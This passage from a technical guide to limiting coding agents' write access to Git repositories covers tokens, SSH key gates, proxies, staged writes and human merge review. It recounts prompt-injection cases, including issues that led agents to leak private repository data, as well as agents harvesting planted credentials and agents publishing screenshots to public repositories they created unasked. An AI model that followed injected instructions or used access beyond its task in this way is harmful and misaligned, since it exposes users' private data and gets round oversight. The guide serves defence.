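| Forgotten write token | A change, comment or new repository that appeared without an unlock | Revoke the token on GitHub | Undo the changes and delete whatever the token published |
| Leaked read-only token | Often none | Revoke the token on GitHub | Replace every credential in the covered repositories |

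The developer should cut off the agent's access before repairing anything. The repair requires a push, and unlocking the key for it could open another approval window.

Damage to code is usually the easiest to undo. `git revert` adds a commit that cancels an earlier one, and a developer whose clone still has the old commits can restore a branch that the coding agent overwrote or deleted. These repairs don't update copies that colleagues have already pulled or undo a deployment that the agent's push started.

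Disclosure is harder to notice, because a fetch leaves no mark in the repository. GitHub shows when each token was last used, which helps if the token should have been idle. Its traffic page counts recent clones but doesn't identify who made them. Disclosure is also permanent. For example, OpenAI closed its model's pull request in the NanoGPT speedrun too late to keep the idea private.

### Integrity and confidentiality

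A read-only token protects against unauthorised changes (integrity) because the server rejects them. It can't protect against unauthorised disclosure (confidentiality), because its purpose is to deliver the code to the coding agent. Once the code is on the developer's disk, GitHub can't control where it goes. In ordinary use the harness already sends parts of it to the company that runs the model, and any program with network access could send it elsewhere.

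Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that together let a prompt injection steal information: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. A read-only token for private code supplies the first condition, and issues, README files and web pages can supply the second. The token weakens only the third, by stopping the coding agent from publishing through most of GitHub. This protection may be incomplete, since users report that read-only tokens can still open issues in public repositories.

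His comment concerns a demonstration in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected Claude Desktop, an AI application, to a GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server, which gives AI agents access to issues, code and pull requests. The account had a public repository and several private ones. The researchers opened an issue in the public repository, as anyone could, and put instructions for the agent in it. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed those instructions, read the private repositories and put private information into a public pull request, including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

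Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code. The AI agent used only access that its user had given it, so GitHub could not solve the problem by correcting the server. Claude Desktop does ask the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow them. The company's first recommendation is to limit the AI agent to the repositories it needs. (It also recommends its own product, which can hold a session to a single repository.)

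This advice fits well with read-only tokens. A developer can create one token for sessions that handle public bug reports and another for work on private code, and give each session only the token it needs. An instruction injected into a bug report then can't make the coding agent read private repositories, because the first token doesn't cover them. The separation is weaker in the other direction, since a fine-grained token for private code can always read public repositories too.

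GitHub has since added several protections to its MCP server, and each covers part of the problem.

- In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began blocking credentials in the server's exchanges with public repositories. GitHub now has this protection on by default, though users can bypass a block. It looks for passwords, tokens and keys, so it would probably have missed a salary or a travel plan.
- In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode. For public repositories, it shows the AI agent only content from people who can push there. It would have hidden the issue in Invariant Labs' demonstration. It also hides bug reports from ordinary users, which are often what a maintainer wants the AI agent to read.
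- A read-only mode lets the AI agent read code, issues and pull requests without changing them. GitHub recommends it for sensitive environments. This limits publishing through the MCP server, but a coding agent with a terminal can use other programs.

These additions did not end the problem. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed a similar weakness, which it named GitLost, in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs an AI agent as part of a project's automated jobs. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow Noma tested could read public and private repositories across an organization and post comments. An instruction in a public issue led the agent to publish private content in a public comment.

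GitHub's safeguards against this did not stop the request. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, the researchers say that no code change can fix the flaw. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, argues that the trick only affects whether an incident starts, and that the amount of damage depends on the AI agent's access. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but GitLost supports it. The workflow did not need to read private repositories to answer a public issue, and without that access it would have had nothing private to publish.

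GitHub also offers lockdown mode for these workflows. It is worth turning on when the agent doesn't need to read text from outsiders, but giving the agent access to fewer repositories protects private code even when a trusted colleague's text contains an injected instruction.

### Credentials in files and old commits

Read access can also lead back to write access, because a credential left in a repository's files or history may still work.

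GitGuardian ran a controlled test of how easily an AI agent finds such credentials, described in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (December 2026). The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, across configuration files, the commit history and side branches. They then directed an AI agent at the repository using a version of ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework, that had no dedicated credential scanner.

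Some prompts told the AI agent to look for exposed credentials, and others only asked it to assess the repository's security. In every run where it investigated, the agent found eight of the nine exposed credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. One it found was a key for Amazon's cloud service that had been in the code for only one commit before being removed.

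This test can't show how often an ordinary coding agent would look for credentials. ARTEX is designed to find weaknesses, and a security assessment is much more likely than a bug fix to prompt a search for credentials. The count also excludes runs in which the agent did not investigate. But the agent used only Git and a standard text-search program, which every coding agent can run, so a developer should assume that a coding agent can find almost any credential in a repository it can read.

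The model in the test declined to use the credentials, but in a real attack that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an AI agent running on ARTEX found an application's secret on public GitHub and used it to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent was taking data from a store of passwords and keys. If a coding agent publishes a credential by mistake, the credential's owner may have only minutes to revoke it before somebody uses it.

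Many owners take years to revoke exposed credentials. Help Net Security reports that more than 64 percent of the credentials GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. After revoking one, the owner should check the access logs for new keys, accounts or permissions created while it was exposed.

Coding agents also add to the supply of leaked credentials. GitGuardian found that AI-assisted code leaked credentials in 2025 at about twice the rate of public GitHub code as a whole. It cautions against blaming the tools for this difference, since developers still decide what to push.

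The approval prompt in the harness can leak secrets, according to a study by Apiiro, an application security company, described in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. When a user of Claude Code approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. Claude Code sets Git on that machine to ignore the file, but this doesn't protect a clone on another machine or a file that somebody has already committed.

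Apiiro found public copies of `.claude/settings.local.json` in 103,617 repositories, and 1,994 of those, about 2 percent, exposed credentials. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with real credentials, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file. A careless approval in the harness can therefore expose credentials much later, when the developer unlocks the SSH key for a push that looks harmless. Checking the list of changed files for this file before pushing takes a few seconds and can prevent the exposure.

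Before giving a coding agent read access, a developer can scan the repository, including old commits and side branches, for credentials and revoke any that turn up. Scanners help, but Cybernews reports that they mostly look for known key formats and often miss an ordinary password in the middle of a command. Cloning only the latest version also gives limited protection, because the agent can use its read-only token to fetch the rest of the history later.

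### Glow's study of published screenshots

A coding agent can also publish private material elsewhere, even when the push gate works perfectly. The security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* on 29 September 2026 that it had found more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at over 300 organizations (343, according to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*).

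In each case that Glow investigated, a developer asked a coding agent to change how a program looked and to show reviewers the result with screenshots. GitHub's website lets a person add images to a pull request, but its command-line tool could not do this until September. The agents therefore put the images in public repositories, where reviewers and everyone else could see them.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a coding agent created a public repository in a developer's personal GitHub account, exposing screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* explains that the manufacturer's security team missed the leak because the agent ran on a laptop and the images were outside the manufacturer's GitHub organization. The screenshots were still online when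 Glow got in touch.

At a software vendor, coding agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen of the agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every task. They uploaded over a thousand images and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release. The company accounts for roughly 8 percent of the images in the study. Deleting the uploads would not have been enough to fix the problem, because the skill would have led the agents to publish more on the next task.

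Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the model Opus 5, on a private repository containing a small Minesweeper game. The coding agent correctly inferred that reviewers would see broken images if it stored the screenshots in the private repository. To avoid that, and to keep extra files out of the private repository, it created a public repository for the screenshots. Nobody had injected an instruction, and the coding agent had understood the task, so this resembles what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

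Glow sells security products and did not name the organizations in its study. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that Glow has not explained how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders downloaded any. About a third of the organizations had developers who used gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for reviews. At several large organizations the coding agent had found the tool itself, but elsewhere a developer may have installed it deliberately. The total is therefore an uncertain measure of how many screenshots coding agents published on their own initiative. The individual cases and the laboratory test are better evidence that they can do so.

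### The credential that would have prevented it

A gate on pushes to the work repository would not have stopped these leaks, because the images went to a different repository. In 93 percent of the cases, an employee had created that repository under their own username, where the organization's branch protection doesn't apply. The push to the work repository contained a legitimate code change, so the developer would have had good reason to approve it, and the approval dialog would have listed the expected repository and commits.

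Requiring an unlock for every SSH push would not have been enough either. GitHub doesn't create a repository in response to a push, so a coding agent that created one presumably used a token with write access, such as gh's stored login. It could have used the same token, without the SSH key, to upload the images over HTTPS or attach them to a release through the web API. Glow found images in releases, where they don't appear in the repository's list of files.

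If the coding agent had used a read-only token instead of gh's usual login, GitHub would have refused to create the repository, and the agent would have had to report that it couldn't show the screenshots. A fine-grained token with write access only to the private work repository, like the one in Lee's sandbox, should also have worked, because creating a repository requires a separate permission. Either token protects against this only if every broader token has been removed from the machine.

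Neither token would have stopped the coding agent from uploading the screenshots to a public site other than GitHub. The agent had made them on the developer's machine, so it needed no permission from GitHub to read them. Preventing such an upload would require limiting which servers the agent can contact. Help Net Security also reports that Glow advises security teams to configure coding agents so that they don't work unattended. This would help if the person supervising noticed that a new repository was public, which is easy to miss in a long series of approvals.

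GitHub has since removed the original obstacle. On 1 September 2026, it added an `--attach` option to gh, which uploads an image directly to an issue, pull request or comment (GitHub, 2026). The option requires write access to the repository, and at release it accepted only gh's own login token or a classic token. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records an October change under which the server determines which GitHub App tokens can attach files.

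The new option gives coding agents a safe place for screenshots, but it also gives developers a reason to restore the kind of token that made the leaks possible. A broad login that can attach an image to a private pull request can usually also create a public repository. In the two-credential design, a person opens the pull request anyway, so the agent can save screenshots in a local folder for the developer to check and then attach.

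Organizations that want to look for earlier leaks have to search beyond their own repositories. Glow recommends starting with everyone who has committed to the private repositories, including people who have left, and checking the repositories, releases and gists (short shared files) in their personal accounts. Most scanners read text and would miss a password in a screenshot. After removing such screenshots, the organization should replace any credential legible in them.

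## What the gate costs in interruptions and delay

Unlocking a key takes a few seconds, and few developers would mind doing it for each push. Problems arise when prompts appear for things other than pushes, or when a coding agent needs an unlock and nobody is there. A developer who gets annoyed enough will remove the gate by caching the passphrase or giving the agent a writable token.

### Prompts from background fetches

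In *Frequent “Unlock SSH key” prompt in Agent Window*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a July 2026 build of the editor, a user reports getting the prompt many times a day while only chatting with the AI model, and not about code. Cursor replied that the window contacts the Git server in the background, for example when the user switches chats, to display the state of branches and pull requests. It runs commands such as `git fetch` and `git ls-remote`, which lists the server's branches without downloading them. These commands change nothing on the server, but each one needs the key when it connects over SSH.

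Cursor suggested loading the key into ssh-agent and storing its passphrase in the Mac's Keychain, so the user would type it only once per login session. This stops the repeated prompts and keeps the passphrase secret, as the user had asked, but it removes most of the gate because the coding agent can then use the key without the user unlocking it again.

The user instead turned off `git.useIntegratedAskPass`, the setting that controls the editor's own passphrase dialog, and the prompts in the agent window stopped. The key stays locked, and background commands that need it presumably fail. This is much better for the gate, though Cursor warned that an occasional system prompt could still appear.

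1Password users have had the same problem for years. *request*, a forum post by wiredhost, describes an editor plugin that checks Git over SSH every ten minutes, so 1Password keeps prompting for approval. Another user in the thread unlocked 1Password for a push, then seconds later had to cancel a deployment, unlock 1Password again, restart the deployment and approve it. Longer approval sessions would help both users but weaken the gate.

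If every SSH login needs an approval and an editor fetches every ten minutes, the developer gets 48 fetch prompts in eight hours. If the developer also pushes six times, the total rises to 54, and only 11 percent of the prompts concern a change to the repository. A second editor fetching on the same schedule raises the total to 102 and lowers that share to about 6 percent.

| Arrangement | Prompts a day | Prompts for a push | Can a coding agent push without a prompt? |
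|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches and pushes both use the gated key | 54 | 6 | No |
| The key stays cached for the login session | 1 | At most 1 | Yes, after the first unlock |
| Fetches use a read-only token, pushes use the gated key | 6 | 6 | No |
| The same, with all finished work pushed once a day | 1 | 1 | No |

Caching the key and pushing once a day each require one daily unlock prompt, but only caching leaves the key unlocked for the rest of the day.

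Background fetches also make the timing of a prompt useless as a warning. When a user gets 48 unexpected prompts a day, a prompt caused by a coding agent's unwanted push looks like one from another fetch.

### How attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it over days and weeks, whereas earlier studies of security warnings had used single sessions.

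In a laboratory experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner once a day for five days and looked at pictures of software, including security warnings, while a camera tracked their eyes. On average, their gaze rested on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

Their field experiment is closer to a developer's situation. For three working weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from a store the researchers had built. The researchers told them to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and the students first had to pass a quiz on the list. At the start, they refused 87 percent of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55 percent, and those whose warnings kept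 changing in appearance refused 76 percent.

These students saw on average 4.74 warnings a day, fewer than the six push prompts in the example above, so moving fetches off the gated key can't be enough to keep a developer attentive.

The researchers' statistical model gives a rough idea of the rate. For an unchanging warning, the odds that a student refuses a risky app start at about 8 to 1, and each further warning multiplies them by e^(−0.027), or about 0.973. The average student saw 71 warnings in total, which gives:

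8 × e^(−0.027 × 71) ≈ 1.2

Odds of 1.2 to 1 correspond to a refusal rate of about 54 percent, close to the observed 55. A developer with 54 prompts a day would reach 71 prompts on the second day, and one with six a day would reach them on the twelfth. The comparison is loose because breaks restore some attention and the students were installing apps for course credit, not protecting a project. But the students at least had a list of permissions to read, while an SSH prompt can look identical for a harmless push and a harmful one.

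Habituation to routine notifications can also carry over to a new security warning. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) recruited 600 people online to sort pictures. Most of them saw one security warning, either after the first picture or after dismissing 14 routine notifications. When the warning was a permission request that looked like the notifications, about 46 percent of the later group accepted it, compared with 25 percent of the early group, or 2.6 times the odds.

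Two file warnings that looked different showed no significant change, although with about 60 people in each group the study could have missed a small one. Some participants saw a picture of a duck instead of a warning and responded to it about equally fast in both positions, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the result. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports three experiments in which a different appearance or way of responding reduced the carry-over.

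A developer can make approval less automatic by reserving one action for pushes. If the same fingerprint unlocks the laptop, the password manager and the push key, scanning it quickly becomes a reflex. A hardware key touched only for pushes, or a passphrase used only for them, is harder to confuse with other unlocks.

### What approval rates leave out

Coding agents produce many prompts of their own, which take up the same attention as the gate's prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97 percent and took this as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

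An approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 has a 97 percent approval rate, and so does a careless user who refuses 30 at random and catches about one of the dangerous ones.

To tell these users apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each tester's coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

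This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though Anthropic published it to support making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. The early figure is more surprising because about 83 percent of testers approved a dangerous command before a long series of prompts could have worn them down. Reducing the number of prompts would therefore solve only part of the problem.

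People seem to think harder about larger and rarer decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that users read the plans, which is a reason to ask for approval of a finished branch instead of every command that went into it. It doesn't measure how much danger they catch, because a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

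Auto mode can handle most of the harness's prompts, leaving the SSH unlock as one of the few decisions a person has to make. Anthropic says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests, but busier developers may be more likely to turn it on. In the March tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions, and Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. The locked key covers part of this gap, because an action the classifier wrongly allows still can't push with the key.

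### Approvals that never expire

Many users respond to repeated prompts by making an approval permanent. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have either used the mode that turns prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" can also leave a password in the project's settings file. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives the example of a saved command that lists a project's closed issues and contains a complete access token.

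Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for these files from 1 to 3 November 2026, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). It found 104,185 copies. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that 1,122 of them, or 1.1 percent, held at least one real secret. Those 1,122 files contained 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for servers and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and the package registry npm.

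Apiiro then added older versions of the file, saved chat transcripts, and a settings file that teams share deliberately, which brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Dividing 1,994 by the number of repositories with a current settings file gives about 2 percent, but this overstates how often the current files leak secrets, because some of the secrets were elsewhere.

Apiiro found that credentials were exposed, but not that anyone had exploited them. It didn't test whether they worked, although one organization that it notified confirmed that its key was live. In a separate count, which Infobae also describes, GitGuardian found 31,088 credentials uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, of which 5,343 (17 percent) worked when detected. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

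Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people had created the exposed files by hand, since Claude Code makes Git ignore the file when it creates one. That explanation is unlikely, because GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. The ignore rule also doesn't carry over when a project moves to another machine.

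GitLab recommends listing the file in the project's own `.gitignore`, which travels with the repository. Scanners alone aren't enough, since iTnews reports that two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files.

A developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for `git push` no longer sees the harness's prompt, but still has to enter the SSH key's passphrase to push, because approving the command in the harness doesn't unlock the key.

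### Overnight and remote work

When the developer leaves, a coding agent can still fetch with the read-only token and commit to the local disk, but its pushes have to wait until the developer returns. Often the wait delays no one, as when the agent finishes at 1 a.m. and nobody will look at the branch before 8. Until the push, the work is on a single disk, so the machine needs a backup.

The wait matters more when the coding agent needs results from the server, as in the many projects that run their full tests only after a push. Suppose an overnight job takes four rounds, each with 20 minutes of tests and 10 minutes of fixes. With a credential that can push unattended, the agent finishes in two hours. If the key is locked, the agent can't get its first test results until morning, and then someone has to unlock the key four times over two hours. Running the tests locally avoids this if the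 project allows it.

Auto mode has a similar limit. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally asks the user to step in. When it runs without a user interface, it ends the process instead, according to Anthropic's March account. An overnight job can therefore end before it reaches a push because no one is there to step in.

A developer who is working remotely is available but can't touch the fingerprint sensor at home. The developer who approves commit signatures on an iPad or Apple Watch ran into this when he left Claude Code working on his Mac. Screen sharing could display the Mac's fingerprint prompt but couldn't send it a fingerprint, and Secretive accepts approvals only locally. He now signs with a key on whichever device he has with him:

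1. Each device has its own key in secure hardware, and he has registered all the public keys on GitHub as signing keys.
2. He logs in to the Mac over SSH with forwarding turned on, so programs there can send signing requests to the device he is holding.
3. Programs on the Mac use one fixed path for the ssh-agent socket. A script points this path to the forwarded ssh-agent while he is connected and to the local one afterwards. A coding agent that has been running since morning can therefore use the new connection without a restart.
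4. Git looks up the key each time it signs, so it doesn't request one that belongs to a disconnected device.

This took some debugging. He once connected from the Mac to itself by mistake, and the script treated the Mac's own keys as those of a remote device. Git then waited for a fingerprint when nobody was at the desk to provide it.

He could use a similar arrangement to approve pushes if he also registered the keys for authentication. Anyone combining it with Swift's configuration would have to change the `IdentityAgent none` setting.

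A passphrase is simpler than a hardware key for remote work. The developer can log in to the home machine over SSH, read the changes, run the push and type the passphrase in the same terminal. A hardware key plugged into the home machine would need someone in the room to touch it.

### Which work suits which arrangement

Reducing the number of prompts has almost no downside, so it is a good first step for every developer. If fetches use a read-only token, the gate prompts someone working alongside one coding agent only for pushes. This suits daytime work with a handful of pushes, and a sandbox can also cut the harness's own prompts. It is less suitable for a developer running many agents at once. Eight agents each pushing six times a day would produce 48 prompts daily, as many as the background fetches did.

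For long jobs that need nothing from the server, I would use one approval for the finished batch. The coding agents commit to separate local branches overnight, and in the morning the developer reviews the branches and sends them all in one push. Anthropic describes a related practice at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, where AI agents work overnight and return finished pull requests for review by morning. People at Nuro review the work after it reaches the server, whereas a locked key lets them review it before it gets there. A batch can grow too large to read, so a developer who has time to review only three branches should push those three and leave the rest for later.

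A write token for a single repository, like the one in Lee's sandbox, is better than a locked key for jobs that have to push while nobody is available, such as the four rounds of tests. As in his design, the repository should be one where an unwanted branch would do little harm, which rules out any whose test jobs can read production passwords. The developer can set the token to expire soon after the job should finish and keep the locked key for every other repository.

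## Gates in a credential proxy or on the server

When a developer unlocks an SSH key, they approve a login before Git has sent anything to inspect. Approval can also come later, when there is more to inspect. A separate program can hold the write credential and ask for approval before using it, a second job can publish what the coding agent has prepared, or the server can require a review before merging a branch into the main branch. These arrangements differ mostly in how much can happen on the server before anyone decides.

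### A helper that asks before each write

ghsudo, a small open-source program, works with two GitHub tokens. The coding agent has a read-only one. The program keeps the write token in an encrypted file, with a separate file for each organization or user account whose repositories the developer works on. A write goes through these steps:

1. The coding agent puts `ghsudo` in front of the command, as in `ghsudo gh pr merge 123 --merge`. The project's instruction file tells it when to do so.
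2. The program works out which account owns the repository and selects that account's write token.
3. A window shows the developer the exact command.
4. If the developer allows it, the program runs the command with the write token in its environment.
5. If the developer refuses, or doesn't respond within 60 seconds, the program exits with an error and the command doesn't run.

The line in the instruction file is only a convenience. If the coding agent omits the prefix, GitHub refuses the read-only token, and the agent has to retry with the prefix.

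A coding agent can comment on an issue or open a pull request, but only after a person confirms it. This solves the problem Swift found most inconvenient in his own setup. A locked SSH key can't require this confirmation, because those actions go through the web API. A refusal also has its own exit code, so the agent can tell it from a technical fault.

The time limit stops the coding agent from hanging, but a developer who steps away for two minutes may return to a refused command. ghsudo also requires a graphical display, because an AI agent could answer a terminal prompt itself. An overnight job therefore can't write anything through ghsudo.

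The window shows a command but not its effect. `git push origin fix-search` specifies a branch but no commits, and a developer can learn even less from a script's name. A developer should refuse any command whose effect they can't work out from the window.

ghsudo needs HTTPS addresses for pushes, but Batchelder's rules send pushes over SSH. The simplest way to combine them is to push with the locked SSH key and use ghsudo only for gh commands. The write token then needs permission to write issues and pull requests but not repository contents, so it can't push code even if something goes wrong with ghsudo.

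The encryption is weaker than encryption with a passphrase. The program derives the key from the machine's identifier, its network name and the user's name, and programs on that machine can read all three. This gives some protection to a file that ends up in a backup, but much less against software running under the developer's account. The documentation also wrongly suggests a classic token with the `public_repo` scope as a read-only token, but that scope allows writing to public repositories. A fine-grained token avoids this problem.

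### Proxies that can read a push

A write credential is safer on a machine or in a process that the coding agent's commands can't reach. Anthropic uses this arrangement for Claude Code on the web, its cloud version of the coding agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy, a program that stands between Git and GitHub and passes requests on:

1. Git, running inside the sandbox, sends its request to the proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose.
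2. The proxy checks this credential and the contents of the request. For a push, it checks that the branch is the one configured for the session.
3. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

The GitHub token never enters the sandbox, so nothing running there can leak it. Anthropic uses a fixed rule to limit where the coding agent may push, instead of having a person approve each push. A person decides later whether to merge the branch.

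The proxy can check the branch because, over HTTPS, it can read a request before adding the credential. Git sends a credential with each HTTPS request, whereas an SSH login finishes before the client names an operation. The URL identifies the repository, and the push contains the branch names and commits, so the proxy has all of this information before it decides whether to forward the push.

A proxy could hold a push, show a person the repository, branch and commits, and forward it only after approval. To show a readable diff, it would also need its own copy of the repository, because a push contains only what the server lacks. This approval prompt would be much better than any an SSH program can offer. Anthropic describes only automatic checks.

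The same announcement reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes the reduction to the sandbox on a user's own machine, which lets commands write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Neither account gives a figure for the Git proxy. The 84 percent figure dates from when Claude Code required approval for most commands by default. Now that a classifier handles most of those requests, a sandbox probably prevents fewer prompts than it did then.

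Developers can also run their own proxy, such as ghp, which issues short-lived tokens to coding agents without giving them the real GitHub credential. A developer can limit a token to particular repositories and permissions, such as reading contents and writing pull requests. Tokens last 24 hours by default, and the developer can revoke one at any time.

A ghp token created with neither a repository nor a list of permissions can do everything the underlying credential can. A token with permissions but no repository can still exceed those permissions through GraphQL, one of GitHub's two web APIs, because the proxy doesn't apply them there. Setting both limits closes this gap because the proxy then refuses all GraphQL requests, though gh commands that rely on GraphQL will fail.

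GitHub enforces the limits of a fine-grained token, whereas a proxy's limits depend on the proxy's own code. Anthropic reports that established components such as virtual machines and system-call filters held up across its products, while its own additions had flaws. In one case, the network proxy for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, failed because it checked which site the traffic was going to but not whose account it used there. Anthropic has since added the missing check. A Git proxy should check the repository, the branch and the kind of change, and the credential it uses should cover only the repositories the coding agent needs.

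### Staged writes

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the service involved in the GitLost disclosure, the AI agent prepares changes with read permissions, and a separate job publishes them after the agent has finished. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that removing the agent's credentials isn't enough by itself, because an agent misled by an injected instruction could still flood a project with pointless issues, or put harmful links in them, if something else carried out its requests without checking them.

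For a code change, the process runs as follows:

1. The agent works in a container with read access to the repository and a restricted network. A separate proxy holds the credential for the language model.
2. When the agent wants to open a pull request, it records a request. The system saves its commits as a patch, a text file of changes.
3. Ordinary code filters the requests. It drops kinds of operation that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces limits on their number, and removes secrets and unwanted links.
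4. A second AI agent, in a job without write permission, reads the requests, the patch and the original task. If it finds a leaked secret or malicious code, the run stops before anything changes.
5. A job with write permission applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, each kind of write has its own permissions, so the job that adds a comment can't push code. *Security Architecture* also acknowledges that if the author gives a job too much permission, the later stages don't correct it.

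GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists sensible default limits on the code changes an agent can submit. A run can open one pull request, with at most 100 changed files and a patch of up to 1,024 kilobytes. The pull request starts as a draft, and the agent can't override this. The system refuses patches that touch package lists, README files, instruction files for coding agents, or any top-level folder whose name begins with a dot, including `.github`, which holds the workflow files. If an agent needs to update a dependency, the workflow's author has to relax these limits for that workflow.

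If someone changes the main branch while the agent is working, the write job tries to apply the patch to the new version. If that fails, it applies the patch to the version the agent started from, and the pull request shows the conflicts for a person to resolve.

Not every write needs a person's approval. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that the system can publish content automatically and, with an experimental option, merge pull requests. A draft pull request waits for review, but a comment is public as soon as the job posts it. The filters can recognise a password more easily than a confidential plan written in ordinary sentences. The second AI agent may do better, but by default it uses the same kind of model as the first and could miss the same things.

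GitHub says the separation requires one extra job. On a single machine, a developer can get most of the benefit by keeping the coding agent in a sandbox like Lee's with a read-only token, and reading each branch before unlocking the SSH key to push it. The developer then replaces the filters, the second AI agent and the write job. This manual review is thorough but doesn't scale to dozens of runs a night.

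### Jobs that start before anyone reviews

Many projects run tests whenever a branch is pushed to the server. The tests come from that branch, so a coding agent may have written or edited the code that runs. If the tests can read deployment passwords, a mistake or an injected instruction could cause damage before anyone has reviewed the pull request.

A person who unlocks an SSH key for each push can read the branch before the agent pushes it. A proxy that checks only the branch name doesn't give them that chance, and neither does a rule that applies at the merge.

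In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the default is cautious. GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains that pull requests created with the standard token of GitHub Actions don't start the project's tests. GitHub introduced this behaviour to stop automated jobs from setting each other off endlessly, but it also means that unreviewed code doesn't run there. (CI, for continuous integration, is the usual name for these automatic tests.)

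The drawback is that the reviewer gets a pull request without test results. An author can supply a second token, which the system uses to push an empty commit that starts the tests, but this also brings back the risk. The second token also needs write access to the repository's contents, so its owner should limit it to the repositories involved.

If tests have to run before review, the project can limit what they can reach. Tests on unreviewed branches should have no production passwords, and deployment should be a separate job that waits for a person to approve it. GitHub lets a project store passwords in a protected environment and require a reviewer's approval before a job can use them. These precautions are useful even with a locked SSH key, because a reviewer can miss a harmful line in a test script.

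### Review at the merge

Many teams already have a human gate on the server. The coding agent pushes to its own branch and opens a pull request. Automated checks run, and a person reads the changes. GitHub's branch protection rules, which set who can change a branch and what review is required, block the merge until someone other than the author approves.

This gives the reviewer far more information than an unlock prompt. They can read the whole change, see the test results and ask for corrections, and they make only one decision even if the work took many pushes. The coding agent can also fix failing tests overnight without waking anybody. The drawback is that the agent holds a credential that can write to the server, and its commits reach the server before anyone reviews them.

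The rule also depends on each account belonging to one person, because GitHub checks that the approval came from a different account than the author's. If a coding agent opens pull requests under its user's name, that user can't approve them, because GitHub counts them as the author. If the agent can submit reviews under its user's name, it can approve a colleague's work, and the record will show an ordinary human approval.

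A coding agent therefore needs its own machine identity, either a bot account or a GitHub App. A developer working alone needs this for the merge gate to work, because they can approve the bot's pull requests but not their own.

A separate identity creates another problem. The blog post *GitHub has to change* points out that a bot with enough access to open pull requests can also approve them, so a colleague could keep asking the bot until it approves something that needed human attention. The post's workaround is to put all the people in a team, make that team the owner of every file, and require an owner's approval, so that the bot's approvals don't count. The post calls this "stupid" and says GitHub should treat agents as a distinct, less trusted kind of user. It also says GitHub makes it hard to confine an agent to one branch, a restriction that a Git proxy like Anthropic's can enforce.

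### Who approved the merges at Bashi AI

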